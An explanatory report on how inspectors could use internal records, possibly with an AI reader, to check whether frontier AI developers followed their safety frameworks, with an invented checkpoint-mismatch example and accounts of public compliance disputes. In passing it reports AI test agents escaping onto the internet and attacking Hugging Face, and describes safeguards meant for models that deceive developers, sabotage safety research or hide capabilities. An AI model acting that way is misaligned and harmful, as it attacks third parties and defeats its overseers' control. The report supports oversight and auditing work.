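# Checking from internal records whether AI developers followed agreed safety and security procedures

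## What is being checked, and why look in internal records?

Developers of the most capable AI models work under rules about severe risks, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no human in charge. Many of these rules are the companies' own. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit such risks. Twelve companies had one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, will require the largest developers to have a framework from 2028 and to hire an outsider every year to audit whether they followed it.

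Most of the evidence for that audit will be in the developer's own files, such as test results, approval tickets, access logs and chat messages. There is probably far more of it than a team of people could read. One proposal is to use an AI reader, which is one or more language models that search and judge the developer's internal records for an inspector. The inspector might be a regulator, an auditor, a rival company or another state.

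### Three procedures

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, so that the developer can fix the weaknesses before release. It overlaps with the wider practice of evaluation, in which testers give a model questions and scenarios and study its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting that ends in a decision on whether to release the model.

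Programs can also do the testing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in October 2026 that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with its bug bounties, in which outsiders hunt for flaws in return for a reward. Both were used to test classifiers, which are programs meant to block help with biological weapons. Across 8 questions and 3 generations of classifier, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. These results are Anthropic's own, and the detailed write-up has not yet been published. Automated testing matters to an inspector because the program that runs a test can also log it, so nobody has to decide afterwards what to record.

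Weight security means protecting a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. A thief who copies them has the model without the developer's filters around it. The Illinois Act refers to "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", which includes tampering as well as theft, and employees as well as hackers. In practice, weight security involves many small measures, such as controlling who may open which files, protecting data centres with guards and locks, and noticing odd transfers quickly. Unlike a red-team exercise, this work has no end date. Weights that are safe in March can be exposed in April, so an inspector has to ask about a whole period.

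Before a model is put to use, it must pass a deployment review, in which a responsible executive or committee examines the test results and safeguards and decides whether to approve it. Illinois calls for frameworks to cover this review both for public release and for extensive use inside the company. Internal use is easier to overlook because no launch announcement records when it began.

### The records a developer makes anyway

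Developers don't need to start keeping records for inspectors, because their ordinary work already produces them. Homewood and colleagues listed the sources an outside reviewer could use and rated how confidential each one is. The table groups some of these sources by who or what typically creates the record.

| Record | Who or what makes it | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation charts, signed management statements | Management | Low |
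| Board minutes | The board's secretary or lawyers | Medium |
| Process documents, reports on experiments and incidents | Staff who run the process | Low |
| Approval emails, request tickets | The person asking and the person approving; ticketing software usually adds names and times | Medium |
| Team messages, urgent escalations | Any employee | High |
| Evaluation results | Test software, running tests that staff designed | High |
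| System logs | Machines | High |

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary in favour of inspections inside AI companies, adds code repositories and compute telemetry (automatic records of what a company's processors are doing). It also claims that most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. If so, these companies hold more detailed records than most auditors in other industries see.

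Machine-made and human-made records have different weaknesses. A log can show that a certain account opened a certain file at 14:02, but usually not why. A ticket or message gives the reason, but its writer may have wanted the release to go ahead. AI systems now write records too, so an AI checking the records would be reading some text that another AI wrote. Anthropic says its models are increasingly relied on for high-stakes code, and it counts AI systems among the "insiders" whose behaviour it wants to monitor.

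Published documents are a poor substitute for internal records. Developers usually release a model with a "system card" that reports evaluation results, but NPR found that these can give little detail about how the company reached them. Homewood and colleagues think that a review confined to high-level documents such as charts and minutes gives limited assurance, because the reviewer has no logs or messages to compare them with. Interviews help, but employees hold things back because they worry about retaliation, their pay, or confidentiality agreements. Those pressures have less effect on messages sent during the work, before anyone knew an inspector would ask. Still, staff who expect a reviewer to read their messages may move sensitive conversations somewhere that leaves no record, and missing records are a problem for both human and AI reviewers.

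### Compliance and adequacy

Compliance is doing what the rules say. Adequacy is whether the rules, as carried out, reduce the risk enough. The two come apart easily.

A framework's only rule on outside testing might be that an independent group must examine each model before release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its public release in 2026. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and in the end got four days, according to a disclosure that NPR reported. Under the voluntary standard behind that disclosure, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. A developer that gave its testers four days would still comply fully with the framework's rule. The records would show that an outside group had finished a real test before the release date, and an AI reader would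 be correct to report compliance. But the approval ticket would not show whether four days were enough to find a dangerous capability, which depends on the biology and the test design.

Some rules are so loose that complying with them means little. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 policy, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The company complies with this whether or not it consults anyone. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites similar wording as a commitment that nobody can meaningfully audit. Homewood and colleagues propose naming the condition that triggers the consultation, so that it becomes a requirement a reviewer can check. Whoever drafts the framework has to do this, because a reviewer can't fix the wording afterwards by reading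 the records more carefully.

### Who wants the check, and what obliges a developer to accept it

Almost nobody knows whether a framework was followed except the people who carry it out. Homewood and colleagues count governments, customers, the public and rival developers among those who don't know, along with the company's own board, senior managers and staff on other projects. Rivals have a particular reason to care because some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already deployed. One developer's shortcut can therefore loosen the standard for others.

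The oldest duty is one that developers took on voluntarily. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning outside reviews of their compliance with their frameworks. A company can withdraw such a commitment, and is then no longer bound by it.

In Europe, the relevant text is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU's AI Act. Homewood and colleagues reported that the Code's third draft recommended that companies assess whether they will adhere to their own frameworks. That is a self-assessment, and the draft's wording does not show what binds developers today. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that the AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but does not require them.

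Illinois goes furthest by requiring audits. Its Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, so as of December 2026 no developer has had to undergo an audit under it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that the comparable California and New York laws don't require such an audit. New York's bill once did, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that the provision was dropped during negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

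The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, and the state of its internal controls. A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty that is small for a company of its size, at up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

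Several details of the Act bear on an AI reader:

- The developer may insist that review happens on its premises and may forbid copying or removing material. The audit provisions do not mention AI tools, but a reader that had to send documents to an outside server would run straight into those restrictions.
- A developer may change its framework during the year if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The reader has to know which version applied on the day in question.
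- The developer must keep the audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. The same section sets no retention period for the tickets, logs and messages underneath it.

The Act also requires frameworks to describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before deployment. An auditor can therefore check that the review took place without having to decide whether it reached the right answer. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the requirement "relatively modest" for that reason.

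At the federal level there is only a voluntary accord. On 29 September 2026, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor that assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. These layers do not mention weight security. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), though President Trump called it "morally binding".

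The deadlines came later, in a White House statement of 3 December carried in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are to be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committee meet by the same date. An auditor hired on schedule could therefore spend a month without agreed minimum standards to audit against.

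### The proposal for an AI reader

The clearest public statement of the idea is in the AI Frontiers commentary of 5 August 2026, which discusses a possible agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. The commentary proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which human inspectors from both countries would work inside the companies, with physical access to the buildings and read-only access to communications, worklogs, code and compute telemetry. This is its answer to sceptics who say that such a deal must wait for monitoring technology that can resist a hostile state. For help, the inspectors might direct the company's own AI agents, or trusted external ones, to "read through troves of company data in search of potential violations for further review".

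That sentence is all AI Frontiers proposes about AI reading. It gives no measure of how accurately an AI would do the job, and a human still follows up whatever the AI flags. Policing a slowdown also differs from auditing a safety framework. The inspector is looking for something that should not exist, such as an unapproved training run, and one solid find is enough to show a violation. It is harder to confirm that required work such as red-teaming took place, because somebody could have written a document titled "red-team report" without doing the work.

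Anthropic has a superficially similar plan. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, includes moving toward an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. The company aims to establish "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" and to have AI analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. The goal was still open in the roadmap's update of 19 October 2026.

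The goal is meant to help Anthropic oversee itself by catching theft, sabotage and manipulated training. It does not include letting an outside inspector see the records or run the analysis, and Anthropic would decide which activities are "critical" enough to record. A separate goal, due on 15 December 2026, is a policy proposal on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The proposal is to cover what access they need. The roadmap does not connect the two goals. If Anthropic did open the central records to such evaluators, they would have much of what an AI reader needs in one place, but the company under inspection would have assembled it.

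## What evidence would show that a procedure was carried out?

A commitment in a safety framework is usually too general to compare with a log file, so someone first has to decide which events would count as keeping it. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways of doing this, and the choice affects how much of the checking an AI reading the records could do.

### From a promise to a list of checks

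The easiest method is to grade compliance with the framework as written. A reviewer marks each commitment, such as "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report", as passed or failed, or as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. Outsiders can easily follow the result because each grade corresponds to a sentence they can look up. But two reviewers can read the same sentence differently. One might accept a single email from a friendly professor as external feedback, while another might want a signed report from an independent laboratory. An AI reviewer would face the same choice, and its verdict would be hard to interpret unless it reported which reading it used.

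Alternatively, the company can translate the commitments into a control framework. A control is a policy, process or technical measure that changes a risk. The company, or a firm it hires, lists the outcomes that must hold for each commitment to be met, and then the controls that should produce them. Homewood and colleagues give a mock example about a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use. The desired outcome is that the safety case stays accurate after deployment. There are five controls:

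- two staff members have the job of monitoring the safety case
- the on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback
- the company reviews its threat model every quarter
- the team holds a check-in meeting about the safety case after each release.

Each control gets a yes or a no. The reviewer tests a random selection and reports any deviations.

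The last option is a process framework, which grades how mature a process is on a five-level scale. Suppose a company has committed to forecasting when its models will reach dangerous capabilities. It is at level one if it does little or no forecasting. It is at level three, which is often the target, if it forecasts consistently and uses the results in its decisions about preparedness. The framework suits continuous work, such as securing model weights, better than single events, because a company could have a mature red-teaming process and still skip it for one release.

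The control framework is probably the best of the three for confirming that something happened, since many of its questions have yes-or-no answers that a record can supply. But the company may write the controls itself and could favour ones it already meets, so an inspector has to compare the list of controls with the framework before comparing the records with the list. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between a control's design (whether it would manage the risk if everyone followed it) and its operation (whether it worked in practice). Logs and tickets help most in judging operation.

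### Four kinds of information

Homewood and colleagues sort the available evidence into structural, procedural, operational and technical information. The quarterly threat-model review from their example shows what each kind contributes.

Structural information describes how a company intends to govern itself. An organisation chart might show who is responsible for a threat-model review, but it can't show that the person did anything. Procedural information describes how the company puts its intentions into practice, such as the instructions for the review, the ticket that opened it and the email that approved the result. Operational information comes from the daily work, such as messages between the participants or an interview with one of them. Technical information comes from the models and the systems around them, and the review might produce little of it beyond a changed monitoring rule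 or a new evaluation.

Having several kinds of record helps an inspector find contradictions between them. Suppose a ticket records that staff updated the threat model in June, but their messages from that month show them agreeing to postpone the update until autumn. The inspector can then ask about an update that would have looked complete from the ticket alone.

### Five claims to test

Financial auditors divide a company's accounts into separate claims, called assertions, and gather evidence for each. The US standard on audit evidence for public companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 1105*, has five categories of assertion. Occurrence (which the standard groups with existence) and completeness apply well to safety procedures. The rest concern the value, ownership and presentation of items in the accounts, so they have little relevance to a procedure such as a red-team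 exercise.

The standard allows auditors to use other assertions if these are enough to identify how the accounts could be wrong. For AI safety procedures, timing, authorisation and accuracy are sensible additions. Auditors following the standard already inspect records for evidence of authorisation and test the accuracy of information the company produces.

| Claim | Question about a red-team test | Example of a failure |
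|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Did the recorded test take place? | A report describes a test that nobody ran |
| Completeness | Do the records include every test they should? | Staff file three good results and leave out a bad one |
| Timing | Did the test end before the decision, and did the decision come before the release? | The approval came two days after the release |
| Authorisation | Did a person with the authority to approve the release do so? | A product manager closes a ticket reserved for the safety committee |
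| Accuracy | Do the details match what happened? | The report has the right date and the wrong model version |

Testing for occurrence and testing for completeness require searches in opposite directions. To test occurrence, an AI reader starts from an entry in the record and looks for other traces of the same event. To test completeness, it has to start from another source, because it can't find a test that is missing from the red-team folder by reading the folder. It could start from the list of jobs that ran on the company's processors, for example, and look for the entry that each job should have produced.

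Automation could make both searches more thorough. Under AS 1105, examining every item instead of a sample might be appropriate when an auditor can automate the procedure effectively. An AI reader could in principle compare every release in a year with its tests and approvals.

### What red-teaming leaves behind

A real red-team exercise should leave at least six traces:

- **Test transcripts.** These contain the testers' prompts and the model's replies. Gomez and colleagues list the raw logs among the evidence an auditor should see, including the attacks that testers tried. A summary report is weaker evidence because its writer can describe attacks that nobody made.
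- **Compute jobs.** Running the model takes processor time, and the scheduling software should record when each job ran, under which account and with which version of the model. Ten minutes of processor time would not fit a report of thousands of long conversations.
- **Staff hours.** Calendars, timesheets and contractors' invoices give a rough idea of the effort. They are least useful for salaried staff, who may not log their hours at all.
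- **Findings.** Each successful attack should have a description, a severity rating and somebody responsible for dealing with it.
- **Fixes.** A code change or training run should refer back to the finding, and a retest should follow. Gomez and colleagues would have auditors check that the fix deals with the cause of the problem instead of blocking only the prompts that the testers used.
- **A hash of the weights.** This is a short fingerprint that a standard program computes from a file. Identical files give identical hashes, while changing a single weight gives a different one.

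Matching cryptographic hashes show that the version deployed is the version that was evaluated. Gomez and colleagues include this check in their list of sample tests. An AI reader needs little capability to do it, since it only has to compare two strings.

A developer may compress the weights before serving them to customers, which changes the hash even without retraining. The records then need to show how the served file was made from the tested one. Filters and standing instructions also affect what users can get out of the product, so they need their own version numbers. A matching hash in a test report shows which file the tester named, but proving that the test ran on that file requires further cryptographic methods.

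### What weight security leaves behind

The inspector needs the full history of changes to the list of people who can access the model weights, because the weights have to be secure for the whole period being checked and a list printed on the day of the inspection covers only that day. An AI reader could compare the history with staff records and find, for example, an engineer who left in February but kept access until May.

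Under a two-person rule, nobody may access the model weights alone. Each request should produce a ticket with two names, two times and a reason. A reviewer can then check that the names belong to different people, that the second person had the authority to approve, and that access began only after the approval. The reviewer also has to compare the access log with the tickets, because somebody who bypasses the rule creates no ticket.

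Limits on outbound traffic restrict how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The weights of a large model take up a lot of space, so a low enough limit makes copying them slow and easier to notice. The evidence that a limit was in place is the setting, the history of changes to it and the measured traffic. The history matters because it would show if somebody switched the limit off for a weekend and then restored it, which the current setting would not reveal.

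Alerts are harder to interpret. A month without alerts could mean that nobody attacked or that the detector was broken. Penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, help an inspector tell the difference. The testers record what they did and when, so their report lists events that should appear in the alert log. If they copied a large file at 03:00 on Tuesday and the log shows nothing, the detector failed. Gomez and colleagues also recommend investigating real attacks that the company detected and blocked, since these show how the defences performed outside a test.

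All of this depends on the logs still existing, and they can be lost without anyone trying to hide them. Gomez and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit finding in which a company's normal retention rules had deleted key data about an incident before anyone investigated it.

### What a deployment review leaves behind

A deployment review should leave timestamped records of the material the decision-makers received, their questions and objections, and their decision. The inspector compares those times with the time of release. If the framework also covers internal use, the relevant date may be the first day that employees had wide access to the model, which could be weeks before the public launch.

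Reports change, so it matters which version the committee saw. If the committee approved a model on Monday using a draft report, and the final version on Wednesday added a serious finding, the file will contain a thorough report and a valid approval. Only the report's edit history would show that the committee hadn't seen the finding.

Gomez and colleagues suggest checking unredacted board and committee minutes for deployments that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent. They also suggest looking for cases where the framework stopped or substantially changed a decision. Such a case is good evidence that the review influences some decisions, but a lack of them is ambiguous, since the company may have had only safe models to review or a committee that approves everything.

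If a company has set numerical limits on risk, someone reading its records can compare the decision with those limits. Most of the other material is prose, which can be vague. Minutes that record only that "concerns were discussed", for example, show that a discussion took place but not what the concerns were.

### Replaying the log against the rules

Conformance checking, a technique from process mining, can check the order of steps without a language model. It compares a log of events with a model of the required process and reports the differences. *Internal Auditing and Process Mining* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi) describes event logs as especially valuable for auditing because information systems record data automatically and independently of the person under audit. The records would be less independent at an AI developer whose engineers also run the logging system.

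One version of the technique is token-based replay. In *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, Rozinat and van der Aalst draw the required process as a Petri net, a diagram in which boxes stand for tasks and circles between them can hold tokens. A task can start only if every circle leading into it holds a token. It removes those tokens and adds one to every circle that follows it.

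The program puts one token at the start and goes through the log event by event. If an event appears before its turn, the program adds the missing token, counts it and continues. At the end it consumes the final token and counts any that remain elsewhere. The result is a fitness score:

fitness = ½ (1 − missing/consumed) + ½ (1 − remaining/produced)

Suppose a framework requires six steps in this order: red-team, fix, retest, review, approve, release. A log with all six in order has no missing or remaining tokens and scores 1. If the log skips the review, nothing consumes the token that the retest produced, so one token remains. The approval has no token to consume, so one is missing. The replay produces six tokens, one at the start and one for each of the five logged steps, and consumes six, one for each logged step and one at the end. The score is ½ (1 − 1/6) + ½ (1 − 1/6), or about 0.83.

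A score of 0.83 sounds high for a release that skipped its safety review. If the same process had 40 logged steps and staff skipped only the review, the score would be about 0.976. Skipping several steps in a row lowers the score only slightly more than skipping one because, as Rozinat and van der Aalst acknowledge, any run of skipped steps produces just one missing token and one remaining token. A log with neither a review nor an approval therefore scores 0.8.

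Computing one fitness score for many cases can hide even more. In one example log, an insurer handles 1,459 claims, of which 252 are high-value and require an expert's opinion. Nobody consulted the expert in 51 of those 252, or about a fifth, yet the fitness of the whole log is 0.995 out of 1. The score can even rise as violations accumulate. *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions (Extended version)* (2019) gives an example in which adding a second faulty case to a log raises the score from 0.833 to 0.846, because the new case contains more correct steps alongside its error.

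An inspector should therefore look at where tokens are missing or remaining, and ignore the score. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes how analysts interpret these tokens as local violations, so a missing token can show which activity somebody skipped. One missing token for a mandatory safety step is enough reason to open an inquiry.

The replay can also work on a log that the inspector never sees. *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption* (Rodríguez-Flores, García-Bañuelos and colleagues, 2026) splits the job between the log's owner and the process model's owner. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The log's owner encrypts each event and sends it to the model's owner, who runs one step of the replay and returns an encrypted result. The paper tests the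 method on a synthetic log. This method would protect the contents of an AI developer's log, but the developer would still choose what to encrypt. It would also hold the key to the results, so the inspector would need some further assurance that it reported them honestly.

### A genuine approval for the wrong checkpoint

In this invented example, a developer releases a product called Heron. The developer's framework says that it will "red-team each model before release", and its internal procedure consists of the six steps above. During development, Heron exists as a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different times.

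- **2 to 11 March.** Six testers attack checkpoint A. They save 4,000 transcripts and report three serious findings, one of which is a way to get instructions for making a toxic chemical.
- **12 to 15 March.** Engineers train the model further to fix the problems. The result is checkpoint B, with a new hash.
- **16 and 17 March.** The testers repeat their attacks on B, and all three now fail.
- **18 March.** The safety committee reads the results. One member objects that the retest was short, and the testers add another 200 conversations that afternoon. At 16:20 the chair approves the release of "Heron".
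- **19 March.** The product team finds that B refuses too many ordinary chemistry questions. An engineer runs a small training job to correct this, which creates checkpoint C. Nobody tells the committee, because the team considers the change minor.
- **22 March.** The company releases Heron, and the deployment log records the hash of C.

None of the records are forged. The tests took place, and their transcripts match the compute jobs. The chair had the authority to approve the release and did so four days beforehand. An AI reader that searched for "Heron" would find a test report, three fixes, a successful retest, an answered objection and a valid approval. It would probably report that the company had complied.

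Token replay could also miss the problem, because its result depends on how the engineer labelled the training job of 19 March. Before replaying a log, Rozinat and van der Aalst remove events that match no task in the process model. The six-step procedure has no step called "adjust chemistry refusals", so the job would be removed and the log would score a perfect 1. If the engineer had labelled the job as a fix, the replay would have shown a fix after the approval, with one missing token and one remaining, and the log would have scored 0.875.

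Rozinat and van der Aalst define a separate measure, log coverage, which is the share of log entries that match a task in the model. Here it would be six out of seven. The inspector would know from this that something unexplained had happened, but a real log would probably contain hundreds of harmless unexplained entries.

Comparing the hashes immediately shows that the last test and the approval were for checkpoint B, but checkpoint C was released. This comparison requires the approval ticket to contain the approved checkpoint's hash, and here the ticket contains only "Heron". A reader would have to infer from the committee's papers that the members were discussing B. A mandatory hash field on the ticket would remove the guesswork with almost no extra work.

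*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audit findings state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. If the developer had applied this idea to its own approvals, the approval of Heron would have named B's hash as its condition and lapsed when the team replaced B with C.

The records still can't show whether C is dangerous, so somebody has to test it. The training on 19 March may have changed only C's answers to harmless questions, or it may have undone the fix for the toxic chemical.

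### What remains a matter of judgement

Good records could establish when the Heron tests ran, which checkpoint was tested, who approved the release and what the company released. Each of these questions has one right answer, and two competent readers with the same files should agree on it. They might disagree about whether the six testers made a serious attempt to break the model, because that is a matter of judgment.

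Gomez and colleagues want auditors to confirm that evaluators used rigorous elicitation, meaning that they worked hard to bring out everything the model could do. Transcripts provide some evidence of this. Testers who notice a partly successful attack and spend two hours developing it are clearly trying, but the 4,000 conversations are weak evidence of effort if they are rewordings of the same ten requests. In less clear cases, a chemist and a security specialist could read the same transcripts and disagree about whether the effort was enough. An AI could also assess the transcripts, but an inspector should not give its opinion as much weight as a matching hash.

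A framework can replace some of this judgement with numbers, for example by requiring 300 hours of testing and eight methods of attack. An AI reader could then check compliance, but testers could fill the 300 hours without much effort. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to be able to define the evaluation criteria themselves instead of only validating an approach the company has already chosen.

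If a procedure is worded vaguely, even complete and honest records may not show whether it was followed. Homewood and colleagues quote OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, which described its risk thresholds as "speculative" and said they "will keep being refined". If a ticket from that period rates a model as medium risk, a reviewer needs to know what "medium" meant on that day, which may not be clear from the framework alone. They also quote a 2025 document in which Google DeepMind wrote that it would "expect concrete measures implemented to reach each level of security to evolve substantially". Almost any set of security measures, even one that never changed, would be consistent with that sentence.

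Homewood and colleagues recommend that a company in this position state which sources it will consult for new security practices, how it will choose among them and who is responsible for putting them in place. A reviewer could then check the records for evidence that the company consulted those sources and made its choice, and that the responsible person did the work.

The Heron framework has the same defect. It requires red-teaming "each model", and the product team could argue in good faith that C was the same model as B with a small adjustment. A more precise rule would require the released weights to have the same hash as the weights in the final test, unless the head of safety signs an exemption that describes the change. The reader would then look for a matching hash or a signed exemption, and finding neither would establish a violation. People who understand the model would still have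 to judge whether an exemption was wise.

Homewood and colleagues point out that rigid controls can make it harder for a company to respond to new risks, so some commitments will probably stay loosely worded. An AI reader that can answer only yes or no is likely to judge those commitments poorly. It also needs to be able to answer that the records don't show whether a commitment was met, as human reviewers sometimes do. Homewood and colleagues also suggest requiring reviewers to list the commitments that need more precise wording. The company could use this list when it next revises its framework.

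## What have outsiders learned so far from AI developers' records?

In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute arose from a loosely worded commitment, and both sides argued from public documents. Other outsiders have worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic with access to internal systems, but mainly to study models and the software that monitors them. Hardly any outsiders seem to have been asked to check whether a developer followed a safety procedure and also given the internal records needed to do it.

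### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under the framework. Within days of the model's release, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards that a High rating requires. These safeguards are meant to catch a misaligned model, such as one that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

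According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the allegation could become the first test of that law, SB 53. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

Much of the evidence came from the model's system card. OpenAI wrote in a note there that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous, because a reader could think it required the safeguards for any internal deployment of a model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

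If the broader reading is right, OpenAI's account comes close to an admission. The company had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but the monitor examined a model's actions only after the model had taken them. OpenAI acknowledged that such monitoring doesn't prevent harm in the way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment.

If OpenAI's narrower reading is right, compliance depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated it in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

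Several critics rejected the claim that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it didn't look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, so this account comes from one side of the dispute.

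Internal records could answer some of these questions. Drafts of the framework, and comments on them, might show which reading its writers intended. If somebody at OpenAI first raised the ambiguity months before the release, that would suggest an honest drafting error, but a first mention in the days after the High rating would look more like an excuse. The Safety Advisory Group's minutes might show whether its members discussed the safeguards before approving the release. The records couldn't show whether the model really had long-range autonomy, because OpenAI didn't have a test for it.

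### What California has obtained

In February, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards for large-scale internal use. By then, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

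California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September, then served a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, California Department of Justice, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, CBS News). Because the case centres on the attack, it may never resolve the question that the Midas Project raised about GPT-5.3-Codex.

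The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages exchanged with outsiders, according to a passage relayed in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested this claim, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and has published a detailed technical report on the attack. If the allegation is accurate, even a state with subpoena power had not obtained the kind of material an AI reader would need, so better software for searching records would not have helped.

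### Other disputes over published promises

Google's framework commits it to re-evaluating a model after "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done additional safety evaluations.

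A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, but that is only an inference from the timing and the scores. Google could settle the question by showing an inspector the hashes of both the weights used for Deep Think that week and the weights Google had evaluated.

OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that outside red-teamers had tested the Safety Reasoner, a program that blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests and answers, on earlier models. They spent 3,526 hours attacking it, and the last model they used was GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI also updated the program's configuration a few times during the testing. It judged that the newer model could change some results, "but likely not significantly". An inspector could disagree with that judgement, but would know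 which versions the testers used.

Even a numerical rule can be disputed. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. An AI reader could easily compare the score with the threshold, but it would also need to know whether the rule had an exception for coding models and, if so, when xAI wrote it down.

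The Midas Project made a further allegation against OpenAI in September 2026. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project answered that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

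The published cards don't include the tiers, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned them internally. Someone with access to the assessment files could probably find out in minutes. If the files contained dated tiers for every model, the only remaining dispute would be whether OpenAI also had to publish them. If they contained none, OpenAI would find its position much harder to defend.

Anthropic poses a different difficulty because it has two frameworks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and detailed. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the second as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. She thinks Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass, so an auditor who checked the company against it would probably report compliance. An inspector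 therefore has to say which framework a finding refers to.

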